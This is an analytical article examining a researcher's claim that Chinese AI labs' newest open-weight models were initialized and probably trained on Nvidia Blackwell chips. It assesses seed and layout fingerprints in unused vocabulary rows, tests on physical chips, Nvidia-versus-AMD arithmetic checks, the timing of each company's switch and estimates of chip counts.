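Developers had publicly named the hardware for 24 of the models DePue examined, and according to Unemployment Labs, his readings agreed with them every time. For example, his readings indicated Hopper chips for DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, and their developers had disclosed H800s.

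A search through many layouts wouldn't find the disclosed one 24 times by luck. A systematic mistake is a more realistic worry, and how far the check rules one out for Blackwell depends on how many of the 24 were Blackwell models. In his main findings, DePue gives only the total and names one Blackwell model, Nvidia's own Nemotron-3 Ultra.

Suppose the method misreads a share e of all models made on a given type of chip. The chance that it reads n of them correctly in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a rough upper limit on the error rate after a perfect result:

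```
e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

The table applies this to several possible splits of the 24 models, assuming that all of them were made on either Hopper or Blackwell.

| Blackwell models | Hopper models | Upper limit on errors, Blackwell | Upper limit on errors, Hopper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23 | 95% | 12% |
| 3 | 21 | 63% | 13% |
| 6 | 18 | 39% | 15% |
| 12 | 12 | 22% | 22% |

If Nemotron-3 Ultra was the only Blackwell model, the check by itself says almost nothing about how often the method recognizes Blackwell.

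The Hopper models are still useful because reading a Hopper model as Blackwell would damage DePue's claim most, and the method did not misread any of the disclosed Hopper models this way. Missing a Blackwell model would only have led DePue to report too few of them. The thread rule is also the same for both generations apart from the number of SMs, so correct readings at 132 SMs give some support to readings at 148 and 152.

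However, tests on Hopper models can't show whether another manufacturer's processor might also read as 148 or 152. A model whose traces were too faint to read also wouldn't count as an error, because the check measures how often readings are right, not how often the method can produce one.

### Nemotron-3 Ultra

The fingerprint in Nemotron-3 Ultra indicates 152 SMs, the number on a GB200. The model is a demanding test of whether such a trace can survive, because it has 550 billion weights and Nvidia trained it on 20 trillion tokens of text.

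Nvidia's disclosure covers only a small part of that training. In the model's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia names the GB200 for the long-context extension, a phase at the end of pretraining that taught the model to handle texts of up to about a million tokens. This phase used 33 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the main phase's total. The fingerprint dates from before the main phase, so the disclosure and the reading concern different stages of training.

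The main phase can also be linked to Blackwell through its arithmetic, much of which Nvidia did in NVFP4, a format that stores numbers in four bits. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), a paper on the whole model family, reports that Nvidia used native NVFP4 multiplication for these models, whereas earlier experiments had only simulated the format by rounding numbers and converting them back. Blackwell chips have circuits for native NVFP4 multiplication, but Hopper chips don't.

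That supports the Blackwell reading, but both the GB200 and the B200 can do this arithmetic, so a reading of 148 would have fitted just as well. The case for 152 depends on Nvidia having used the same type of machine throughout. This is plausible, since Nvidia also measured the finished model's speed on GB200s, and in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra Training Recipe*, users launch the later training stages on them.

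Nvidia made two choices that may have helped the trace survive. It kept the vocabulary table in a more precise format than NVFP4, so the rows for unused tokens didn't go through four-bit rounding. It also built the final pretrained model by averaging versions saved at different points in training. A row that training never updated is the same in every version, apart from any weight decay, so averaging would preserve it while blurring weights that were still changing.

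### Tests on physical chips

DePue's search program calculates which numbers a chip should have written and where. DePue ran tests on a physical H100, B300 and GB200 to check whether standard PyTorch writes them there.

According to Antipov, the B300 reproduced 445 of the 469 surviving rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit, and the H100 could not reproduce them. Jones recounts that for Kimi K3, DePue rented a GB200 and started it from the seed he had recovered. It reproduced all 13 surviving rows.

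An H100 could write the B300's layout if an engineer rewrote PyTorch's routine to use 303,104 threads. The H100 failed because DePue ran PyTorch in the ordinary way, which is also how a company setting up a model would be expected to run it.

The tests are most useful as a check on the recipe. DePue had to get many details right, including the version of the routine, the spread of the random numbers and the point in the sequence where PyTorch began filling the table. If he had misunderstood how PyTorch behaves on a Blackwell chip, the B300 would have produced different rows, so hundreds of exact matches make such a mistake very unlikely.

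DePue tested only two of the six models this way, but they cover both Blackwell layouts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has the 148-SM layout, as does MiniMax-M3. Kimi K3 has the 152-SM layout, as do DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3.1-Pro and Ling-3.1-flash. Repeating the test for the other four would mainly confirm their seeds. The seed for Kimi K3.1-Pro is already largely confirmed, because it is the same as Kimi K3's.

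### How an AMD chip can produce the same layouts

AMD's MI300X, a data-centre chip that competes with Nvidia's, has 304 processor cores, which AMD calls compute units. PyTorch also uses 2,048 threads per unit on AMD chips, so an MI300X with all its units in use runs 622,592 threads. That number doesn't match any of the Nvidia chips DePue found, so he could have told an MI300X apart from them immediately.

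But an MI300X can be configured to use only some of its units. With 148 units it runs 303,104 threads, the same number as a B200, and with 152 it runs 311,296, the same number as a GB200. According to Owen, DePue tried this and found that the chip reproduces both Blackwell layouts.

The sigma scores and the held-out test can't separate such a chip from Blackwell, because they measure only the layout.

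### Telling Nvidia from AMD

The formula that turns Philox's output into values from a bell curve usually involves functions such as logarithms and sines, which chips can only approximate. Nvidia's and AMD's approximations can differ in the last few digits, and DePue's test uses one such difference, in a single calculation, to tell the two manufacturers apart.

Most of these differences disappear when software rounds the weights. If Nvidia's chip calculates 0.01230001 and AMD's calculates 0.01230003, both become 0.012 when rounded to three decimal places. The difference survives only if the two results lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, 0.01249999 becomes 0.012, but 0.01250001 becomes 0.013.

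Models are commonly stored in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps 7 binary digits after the first, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format that chips typically use for this calculation. Only a few weights will lie close enough to a rounding boundary for Nvidia's and AMD's results to differ. If DePue searched all 469 surviving rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and each has 4,096 weights, he searched about 1.9 million values. He found 377 where the results differ, which would be about one in 5,100.

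The released weight matches Nvidia's result in 363 of those 377 places and AMD's in none. If an MI300X had set the starting values, the weights should have matched AMD's results instead.

The remaining 14 values match neither company. That is roughly the number to expect from the physical test, in which 24 of the 469 rows differed from the B300's because something changed at least some of their weights after initialization. If the 377 values are spread evenly over the rows, about 19 should be in those 24. So the 14 mismatches don't suggest a third manufacturer.

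The arithmetic test identifies the manufacturer but can't distinguish Blackwell from Hopper, because both do the calculation in the same way. The layout gives the number of threads. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the two together point to an Nvidia chip with 148 SMs, unless somebody deliberately changed PyTorch's thread count. This is the best-supported of the six identifications.

### The five models that remain open

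The same test could not distinguish Nvidia from AMD for the other five models, probably because it needs weights that still have exactly their starting values, and those are rare. Kimi K3 has only 13 surviving rows. If they are as long as the rows assumed for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and differences are equally common, only about ten of their values would differ between Nvidia and AMD. Even slight weight decay would hide those differences, since it would change the weights by far more.

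No number of trained weights can make up for the shortage. Nvidia and AMD chips generate almost identical values, so trained weights that correlate with one chip's values will correlate almost equally with the other's. If the score for Nvidia were 50 sigma, the score for AMD would also be about 50 sigma.

For these five models, DePue therefore has to argue from what is plausible. In Owen's summary, he considers AMD very unlikely because a company would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way. The argument is good, but it assumes that the machines that set the model's starting values also trained it. Initializing a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a company could in principle have initialized the model on a handful of reconfigured MI300Xs and trained it on something else, though it's hard to think of a reason for doing so.

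Because 152 is exactly half of 304, someone who split each MI300X into two equal virtual chips would get 152 units in each, without having Nvidia's layout in mind. Splitting a chip mainly suits small jobs, and each half would have access to less memory, which is a serious disadvantage when setting up a very large model. Still, AMD is a less far-fetched explanation for the four models with 152 units than for MiniMax-M3, since there is no similarly natural way to arrive at 148.

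Other evidence also points to Nvidia. Earlier models from all four companies show Hopper fingerprints, so their engineers had experience with Nvidia's chips and software. DeepSeek released V4-Pro in the same month as V4-Flash, for which DePue has excluded AMD. This supports Nvidia only indirectly, because the two models have different layouts and DeepSeek must have initialized them on different types of machine. Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro share a seed and may share all their starting values, so in practice there are four separate cases to explain, not five.

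AMD is the only alternative DePue has identified, but other companies, including Chinese ones, also make AI chips that run PyTorch. If one of those chips had 148 or 152 cores with 2,048 threads each and its version of PyTorch followed the same rule, it would leave the same layout. A survey of the Chinese chips on the market could show whether any of them meets these conditions. To explain the DeepSeek-V4-Flash result, such a chip would also have to reproduce Nvidia's arithmetic.

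These results support DePue's view that AMD is very unlikely for the five models, and the case is strongest for MiniMax-M3. An AMD origin would still raise the export question, because the company would have had access to the MI300X, an American chip that the US also restricts from export to China.

### What outsiders can check

DePue's public GitHub repository is macrogrants/checkpoint-forensics. Its scripts and sample rows cover only five models, so users can't repeat the full check of all 24.

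Any computer can check a layout, but repeating the AMD test requires either chips from both manufacturers or software that reproduces their arithmetic bit for bit.

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication by early December 2026. Jones said his publication had not reproduced the tests. Tom's Hardware called the evidence "strong", but that was a journalist's assessment of DePue's account. News coverage contains no detailed technical criticism of the method and no reply from DePue to critics. Researchers may have posted checks or objections on X, GitHub or specialist forums without the press noticing.

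The silence is weak evidence in either direction. Three weeks is a short time for a careful replication, although a competent engineer should be able to check a single seed and layout much faster. Independent work would be most useful if it started with the models for which the finding depends most on DePue's word, which are those without samples in the repository and those for which he has reported no test on a physical chip.

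## The six models and the Chinese models that do not match

At each of the four companies, the older models' fingerprints match Hopper and the newest models' match Blackwell. The table lists the eleven models that Unemployment Labs uses to illustrate the change. The last column gives the chip the developer has named, where the nonprofit lists one.

| Company | Model | Released | Reading | Chip named by developer |
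| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | Hopper | H800 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Apr 2026 | Blackwell, 148 SMs | none listed |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | Blackwell, 152 SMs | none listed |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | Hopper | H800 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | Hopper | H800 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | Blackwell, 152 SMs | none listed |
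| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1-Pro | Nov 2026 | Blackwell, 152 SMs | none listed |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 | Apr 2026 | Hopper | none listed |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | Jun 2026 | Blackwell, 148 SMs | none listed |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash | Aug 2026 | Hopper | none listed |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | Oct 2026 | Blackwell, 152 SMs | none listed |

DeepSeek and Moonshot named their chips for the Hopper models, but the list has no such statement for any of the six Blackwell models. This omission alone is weak grounds for suspicion, because many developers never name their chips. *ai hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found this among the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in early May 2026.

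### DeepSeek

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few of these groups for each token. V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights for each token and V4-Flash uses 13 billion. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V4-Flash on 32 trillion, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

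In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Pro beat other open-weight models on general knowledge and matched the leading ones on agent tasks. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. V4-Flash came close to V4-Pro in reasoning when given longer to work on a problem. DeepSeek has since released a newer model, not among DePue's six, which has 552 billion weights and performs about as well as V4-Pro in the comparisons in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

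DeepSeek gives detailed training settings for the V4 models, including the learning rate and the number of tokens per step, but does not name the training chips alongside them. It says it tested one technique, a faster way of dividing the experts among processors, on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek therefore had both kinds of hardware for testing, but this doesn't show which kind it used to train the models.

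DeepSeek also adapted the experts' weights to a four-bit format during post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant. This is at most weak evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwell, which has circuits for four-bit arithmetic that Hopper lacks. Four-bit weights save memory on any chip, and DeepSeek notes that its mix of four-bit and eight-bit numbers runs no faster on existing hardware than eight-bit numbers alone.

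There have been many reports that DeepSeek trains on Ascend chips, though the Hugging Face study found no confirmation in DeepSeek's model cards or technical reports. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, mentioned Huawei's 950 series in a leaked Q&A with investors, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. A company can use both Huawei and Nvidia chips, so none of this contradicts the fingerprints.

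The technical report also confirms that each row of V4-Flash's vocabulary table has 4,096 weights, so DePue's highest score, 1,385 sigma, almost certainly comes from the 469 surviving rows.

However, it is unclear how the rows survived under DeepSeek's settings. DeepSeek lists a weight decay of 0.1 for the vocabulary table and a learning rate of 0.00027 for most of the run. The product of the two is the shrinkage per step, 0.0027%. Training on 32 trillion tokens, at no more than 75.5 million per step, takes at least 424,000 steps. By the end, the unused rows should have shrunk to about a ten-thousandth of their original size or less, yet Antipov reports that 445 of them match the starting values to the last bit.

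The simplest explanation is that DeepSeek exempted the table from weight decay, as many developers do. DeepSeek may instead have written the rows late in training. Engineers who enlarge a vocabulary table often create a new one and copy the trained rows into it, so the spare rows would carry the fingerprint of the machine that made the new table. DeepSeek added a few special tokens to V3's vocabulary for V4, but it describes this as part of preparing the training data, which would normally come before training. Either way, the rows would point to a Blackwell chip, but if they were written late, they would not be evidence of where V4-Flash started. Finding the same seed in the model's trained weights would settle the question, but so much weight decay would make the match extremely faint.

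### Moonshot AI

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights ten days later. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as the largest open-weight release up to that time, with 2.8 trillion weights, of which the model uses 104 billion for each token. It has 896 experts and activates 16 at a time.

K3 performed close to the best closed models when it came out. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites two benchmarks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. K3 ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on one and second to Claude Fable 5 on the other, a benchmark of agentic office work.

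Kimi K3.1-Pro did even better, with a score of 55 from Artificial Analysis (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, but Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each scored two points lower than Moonshot's model. Willison wrote that no open-weight model had come so close to the frontier before. Moonshot offered it to paying customers from 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the open release on 5 November, a week before DePue published.

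Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "3T-class", which fits the size of K3. Because the two share a seed, K3.1-Pro may be K3 with further training.

There are H800 disclosures for K2 and K2.5, but no known equivalent for K3. The US government has separately claimed that Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign ones for K3, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*.

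### MiniMax and Ant Group

MiniMax earns most of its money from consumer products, including the AI companion app Talkie. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that the company favoured many small experts in the series of mixture-of-experts models that preceded MiniMax-M3. DePue estimates that M3 needed about a quarter as many GPUs as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the fewest of the five training runs he assessed.

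Ant Group is best known for the payment service Alipay. Developers generally use "flash" for faster, cheaper versions of their models. DePue's estimate for Ling-3.1-flash is close to the one for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The evidence for both companies is weaker than for DeepSeek and Moonshot. DePue has reported no test of M3 or Ling-3.1-flash on a physical Blackwell chip. His main table also lists no hardware disclosure for the companies' Hopper models, M2.7 and Ling-3.0-flash, so readers can't use it to check either the earlier Hopper readings or the later Blackwell ones against a public statement. The main reason to trust these readings is the method's record on other companies' models.

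### When the companies changed

A model's release date limits how late its training can have started. DePue assumes the main training took two to three months for most of these models and six to eight weeks for V4-Flash. Subtracting two months from the release date gives the latest likely start. For DeepSeek, the table uses V4-Pro.

| Company | Last Hopper reading | First Blackwell reading | Latest likely start on Blackwell |
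| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | V3, Dec 2024 | V4, Apr 2026 | Feb 2026 |
| MiniMax | M2.7, Apr 2026 | M3, Jun 2026 | Apr 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | K2.5, Jan 2026 | K3, Jul 2026 | May 2026 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, Aug 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, Oct 2026 | Aug 2026 |

The real dates are probably earlier, because companies don't release a model on the day its main training ends. For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. If a company did the main training on older chips, it would also have needed more time or more chips.

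The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips for its next model. If the report was right and that model was V4, DeepSeek had the chips at least two months before the limit in the table. A small part of Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, posted six weeks before K3, also matches Blackwell.

It is harder to say when the companies didn't yet have Blackwell, because a model keeps the fingerprint of its first machine however long the company trains it. Moonshot made K2.5 by training K2 further, so the Hopper reading for K2.5 in January 2026 comes from a machine that Moonshot used before K2's release in July 2025. Moonshot could have got access to Blackwell at any time between then and May 2026. M2.7 may similarly have inherited its starting values from an earlier model in the M2 series.

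Even a company that started a model from scratch on Hopper could still have had Blackwell chips. It might have had too few, or been using them for something else. The safest reading of the dates is that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips by early 2026, and the other three companies by the spring or summer.

### Companies whose models still read as Hopper

DePue also examined models from other Chinese companies. The newest ones he could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all had Hopper fingerprints. He found no Nvidia fingerprint in Meituan's LongCat-2.0.

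These results matter because a test that gave the same answer for every new model would be useless. The value of a Blackwell reading depends on how often the method would give one for a model that started on something else:

```
odds after = odds before × P(reading | Blackwell) / P(reading | other chip)
```

Suppose Blackwell and Hopper seem equally likely before the test, and the method classifies 90% of Blackwell models as Blackwell. If it also classified 90% of recent Hopper models as Blackwell, a Blackwell result would leave the odds at 1 to 1. If it misclassified only 5% of them, the same result would raise the odds to 18 to 1 in favor of Blackwell.

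The newest readable models from Alibaba, Tencent and the others still read as Hopper, which suggests that the Blackwell readings don't come from an error affecting all new models. A new version of PyTorch, for example, might arrange random numbers differently, and an analyst could mistake that for a change of chip. Such an error would probably appear in these companies' models too, since they presumably also update their software.

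The readings don't simply depend on release date. Ant Group released Ling-3.0-flash in August, after DeepSeek V4, MiniMax-M3 and Kimi K3, and it reads as Hopper. The company's Ling-3.1-flash came out two months later and reads as Blackwell.

The comparison can't rule out an error that affects only some companies. For example, engineers at one company could have changed their own code in a way that imitates a Blackwell layout. This is far-fetched for V4-Flash and Kimi K3, because ordinary PyTorch on a physical Blackwell chip reproduced the surviving rows. It is more plausible for the other models, but still unlikely, because each company would have had to match a real Blackwell chip's thread count by accident.

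The Hopper readings are also poor evidence that the five other companies have no Blackwell chips. DePue reports the newest models he could read, so a newer one he couldn't read may have started training on different hardware. A company may also use Blackwell only for later stages of training or for running finished models.

One model's fingerprint doesn't identify all the chips a company uses. Zhipu is the only notable developer for which the Hugging Face study found Huawei Ascend chips in training documents, yet its newest readable model has a Hopper fingerprint. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) suggest why both can be true in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*. They cite a Zhipu job advertisement that describes GLM-Image, an image-generation model, as trained entirely on Chinese chips. With 16 billion weights, GLM-Image is probably 10 to 100 times smaller than Zhipu's largest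 models. Their best guess is that Chinese companies often run models on domestic chips but rarely use those chips for the main training of large models.

LongCat-2.0 may be an exception. Meituan says it trained the model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods". An ASIC is a chip designed for a particular kind of work, in this case AI, and a superpod is a large group of chips linked closely enough to work as one machine. The phrase doesn't identify who made the chips. The missing fingerprint is consistent with Meituan's account, but it would also be missing if Meituan had set the starting values on a CPU or picked a long random seed. The result is more useful as a check on DePue's search, because it shows that the search could try a vast number of combinations and still find no match.

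### Responses from the companies and Nvidia

By early December, neither the four companies nor Nvidia appeared to have replied publicly to the finding in English or Chinese. Tom's Hardware and Antipov covered the report within four days of its release, so the companies had reason to know about it. According to China Money Network, DeepSeek also did not respond when asked in December 2025 to comment on the earlier smuggling allegation.

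The four companies could challenge DePue fairly easily if he were wrong, since they know which machines they used and could publish the code and logs from initialization. They also have reasons to stay quiet if he is right, even if they broke no American rule. Ferreira's article says Moonshot got around Chinese import controls as well as US export controls, so a company that confirmed using Blackwell might have to answer to Beijing too. And a company that had started its model on AMD's restricted chips would gain little by correcting him.

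## Whether Blackwell also did the training, and on what scale

None of the four companies has said which chips it used to train its newest models, so outsiders have to infer this from the fingerprints. Initialization takes much less computation than training, so a company could initialize a model on Blackwell, leaving a genuine fingerprint, and then train it on other chips.

How likely it is that Blackwell also did the training depends mainly on how AI companies work. DePue's record on models with disclosed hardware and the dates when the four companies changed also matter.

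### Starting and training on the same chips

A training program normally creates the model and takes the first training step in the same job, so the chips that set the starting values also begin the training. To use different chips for the two steps, a company would have to save the untrained model, copy it to another cluster and load it there. For Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, that would mean moving about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight. The company would gain nothing by it, because Hopper chips can generate random numbers just as well.

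However, companies routinely move models between machines. They save the weights regularly during training so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash, and they can load a saved copy on different chips. A company could also use a mix of chips, as Owen points out. *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's article, likewise says the finding doesn't mean that the companies trained the models entirely on Nvidia chips.

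Training on a mix of Blackwell and other chips seems more plausible than a complete switch away from Blackwell right after initialization. Engineers often test their code on a small system, but they usually discard the test model and start a new one for the full run. The fingerprint would be completely misleading only if a company kept the starting values from a small Blackwell system and did all the training on other chips.

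DeepSeek released V4-Flash and V4-Pro in the same month, but they have different Blackwell layouts. If its engineers had initialized models on whichever spare machine was convenient, the two would probably have the same layout. The difference is easier to explain if DeepSeek initialized each model on the cluster that was going to train it. This is only modest evidence, since DeepSeek may have had several kinds of test machine.

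### What the disclosures add

The fingerprint is created when a model is initialized, but developers who name their chips usually name the ones they used for training. The fingerprint matched the named chips in all 24 models with disclosed hardware, which is therefore also evidence that companies tend to initialize and train a model on the same type of chip.

If developers had started more than about 12% of their models on one type of chip and trained them on another, the chance of 24 agreements in a row would have been less than 5%. Such splits therefore seem uncommon among developers like these.

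This argument is weaker if many of the developers had only one type of chip, which they may have. If all of a company's large GPUs were Hopper, its models would have Hopper fingerprints even if it always initialized them on a separate machine. A mismatch can appear only at a company with several types of chip, as the four Chinese companies probably had by 2026. Unemployment Labs doesn't say in its main findings how many of the 24 models came from such companies. If only three did, the same calculation would allow a split in up to 63% of cases.

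### What the timing adds

All four companies released their first model with a Blackwell fingerprint between April and October 2026, and none went back to Hopper afterwards in DePue's list of eleven models. This is roughly how companies replace their main training clusters. If they had initialized the models on miscellaneous spare machines, the readings would probably be less orderly.

However, the timing is better evidence of access than of training. Blackwell chips may have become easier for Chinese companies to obtain or rent in early 2026. Each company might then have acquired a few, used them for development and initialization, and kept training on a larger stock of Hopper chips. Four companies could have done that within a few months of each other just as easily as moved all their training.

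If Wu and colleagues are right that Chinese companies rarely use domestic chips for the main training of large models, the most likely alternative to Blackwell is Hopper. It would also be odd for a company to initialize a model on Nvidia hardware and then move it to Huawei's, which needs different software.

The US government's earlier claims also point to DeepSeek and Moonshot training on Blackwell, and those claims don't depend on the weights. But according to Ferreira, Moonshot used the chips "to help it train models", so it may have used other chips too.

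Together, this evidence makes it likely that most of the main training for the DeepSeek models and Kimi K3 ran on Blackwell chips. The same is the best explanation for MiniMax-M3 and Ling-3.1-flash, but the evidence for those two is almost entirely what companies usually do.

### Kimi K2.7-Code

A single hardware label would be misleading for Kimi K2.7-Code, from June 2026. Unemployment Labs found that Moonshot built the model on its Hopper-era weights, and that the small part matching Blackwell has the layout of the B200 or B300.

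Engineers often add new components to an existing model, such as vocabulary rows for new markers or a small network that speeds up output by guessing several tokens ahead. If the new block of weights is large enough, it carries the layout of the chip the engineers were using at the time. A model can therefore contain several fingerprints from different dates.

The old weights in K2.7-Code indicate what hardware Moonshot began the K2 series on, before July 2025. The small new component indicates that Moonshot was working on the model with a B200 or B300 by June 2026. A new component is useless until it is trained, and the natural machine to train it on is the one that created it. This is some evidence that Moonshot trained on Blackwell, though perhaps only a little and on a few chips.

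The same model weakens the rule that a fingerprint identifies the training hardware. Someone who examined only its older weights would call it a Hopper model and miss the later work on Blackwell. If Moonshot could move a model from Hopper to Blackwell, it could also have moved one in the other direction.

But Moonshot added the Blackwell part of K2.7-Code after finishing the main training of K2. The change of chips therefore came between two stages of training, whereas the split that would undermine DePue's inference is between initialization and the main run. Moonshot also moved from older chips to newer ones, which a company has an obvious reason to do. It would have much less reason to start on its fastest chips and continue on slower ones, unless it had too few of the fast ones.

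Moonshot also seems to have used two kinds of Blackwell system within a few months, because K3 has the 152-SM layout of the GB200 and GB300. As with DeepSeek's pair, the different layouts suggest that Moonshot didn't create all its new weights on one convenient machine.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash may be a similar case. If DeepSeek wrote the model's unused vocabulary rows late in the run, those rows would show that the model was on a Blackwell chip during training.

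### Kimi K3.1-Pro

Kimi K3.1-Pro and K3 share a seed, which suggests that K3.1-Pro is K3 with further post-training. If so, it inherited K3's fingerprint, as K2.5 did from K2, and Moonshot could have done the additional training on any hardware.

A shared seed doesn't prove this, because engineers reuse seeds. If Moonshot had trained a second model of the same design from scratch, with the same seed and the same type of chip, PyTorch would have written the same starting values and left an identical fingerprint.

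Comparing the trained weights of K3 and K3.1-Pro could show whether Moonshot continued from K3 or trained K3.1-Pro in a separate complete run. If it continued from K3, most of K3.1-Pro's weights should still be very close to K3's, because post-training usually changes a model much less than pretraining does. Two complete runs would have produced very different weights, even from the same starting values. Both models can be downloaded, so an outsider could compare them without searching for seeds or using a Blackwell chip.

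The dates make inheritance from K3 more likely than a new main training run. Moonshot offered K3.1-Pro to customers only 14 weeks after announcing K3. A new run of two to three months would have taken most of that time and left little for post-training and testing, unless Moonshot had begun it before K3 came out.

DePue apparently treats the two models as one run when estimating scale, since his estimates cover all six models except K3.1-Pro. The six fingerprints should likewise count as evidence of at most five training runs.

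### How to estimate the number of chips

Weights contain no record of how many chips a company used. DePue estimates the number from the amount of calculation that training must have required, using a standard approximation:

```
compute = 6 × active weights × training tokens
chips   = compute / (chip throughput × utilization × run length)
```

The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes per token for each active weight, meaning each weight the model uses for that token. Processing the token takes two of these operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more.

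Throughput is the number of operations a chip can perform per second under ideal conditions. Utilization is the share of that throughput the chip achieves in practice, which is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. DePue assumes 35% utilization and a training run of two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash.

The formula can be tried on DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active weights and which DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Nvidia's specifications put the H800's throughput at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. For a run of eight weeks, or 1,344 hours, the calculation is:

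```
compute   = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.29 × 10²⁴ operations
per chip  = 990 trillion × 0.35            = 3.47 × 10¹⁴ operations per second
total     = 9.48 × 10⁹ chip-seconds        = 2.63 million GPU-hours
chips     = 2.63 million / 1,344           = about 1,960
```

DeepSeek disclosed 2,048 chips, so the result is within 5% of the disclosed figure. DePue gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, which corresponds to a run of roughly six to eight weeks.

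This shows that the formula and the assumed 35% utilization are reasonable for one DeepSeek model on Hopper chips. It is not a strong test of the Blackwell estimates, because errors in utilization and run length can cancel out. A utilization of 28% and a run of ten weeks would have given the same number. V3 was also an easy case, since its size, token count and chip type were all public.

The number format can also make a large difference to the estimate. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly with eight-bit numbers, for which the H800's rated throughput is about twice its 16-bit rate. At 35% utilization, that higher rating would have given an estimate of only about 980 chips, less than half the disclosed number. The 35% figure therefore works for V3 as a share of the chip's 16-bit speed. It is less certain that the same share applies to Blackwell, especially if a company used four-bit arithmetic for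 part of the run.

### DePue's estimates for the five runs

Unemployment Labs publishes these estimates, on the assumption that each company trained its model on the type of hardware that initialized it.

| Model | Blackwell chips, best estimate | Range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 | 8 |
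| Kimi K3 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 | 8 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 | 10 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 | 16 |
| All five, added up | 6,600–9,250 | 2,600–27,000 | 10 |

The table assumes that the training took place on Blackwell, so it can't be used as evidence for that. It estimates how many Blackwell chips the company would have needed in that case.

DeepSeek disclosed how many tokens it used, while DePue estimated the number for the other companies, according to Emergent. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 49 billion active weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its main run took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly three times as many as V3's. The following table shows how many GB200s this would require, using Nvidia's rating of about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

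| Length of V4-Pro's main run | 25% utilization | 35% utilization | 45% utilization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 5,990 | 4,280 | 3,330 |
| 2 months | 2,990 | 2,140 | 1,660 |
| 3 months | 2,000 | 1,430 | 1,110 |

At 35% utilization, a two-month run would require a number of chips within DePue's best estimate, and a three-month run would require well below that. The total of about 3.1 million GPU-hours is more certain than any number of chips because it doesn't depend on how long the run lasted.

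The same calculation for V4-Flash gives about 650 to 870 B200s over six to eight weeks, fewer than DePue's 1,000 to 1,500. He presumably assumed a lower throughput for this model or allowed for work that the simple formula leaves out, such as attention. Attention is the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, and it takes more computation as texts get longer. His range for V4-Flash is also proportionally the widest, even though the model's token count is public, so the token count alone does not determine the number of chips.

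Kimi K3 is known to have 104 billion active weights, but its token count is an estimate. Working backwards from the hardware gives 15 to 33 trillion tokens, which is what 2,000 to 3,000 GB200s could have processed in two to three months at 35% utilization. If Moonshot used fewer or more tokens than that, the best estimate for K3 is wrong by a similar proportion.

The only outside figure to compare with DeepSeek's share is The Information's December 2025 report of "several thousand" Blackwell chips. DePue's best estimates for V4-Flash and V4-Pro add up to between 3,000 and 4,000 chips, which fits that report if DeepSeek was using those chips for V4. But "several thousand" would fit almost any total near that size, and DePue knew of the earlier press reports when he made his estimates.

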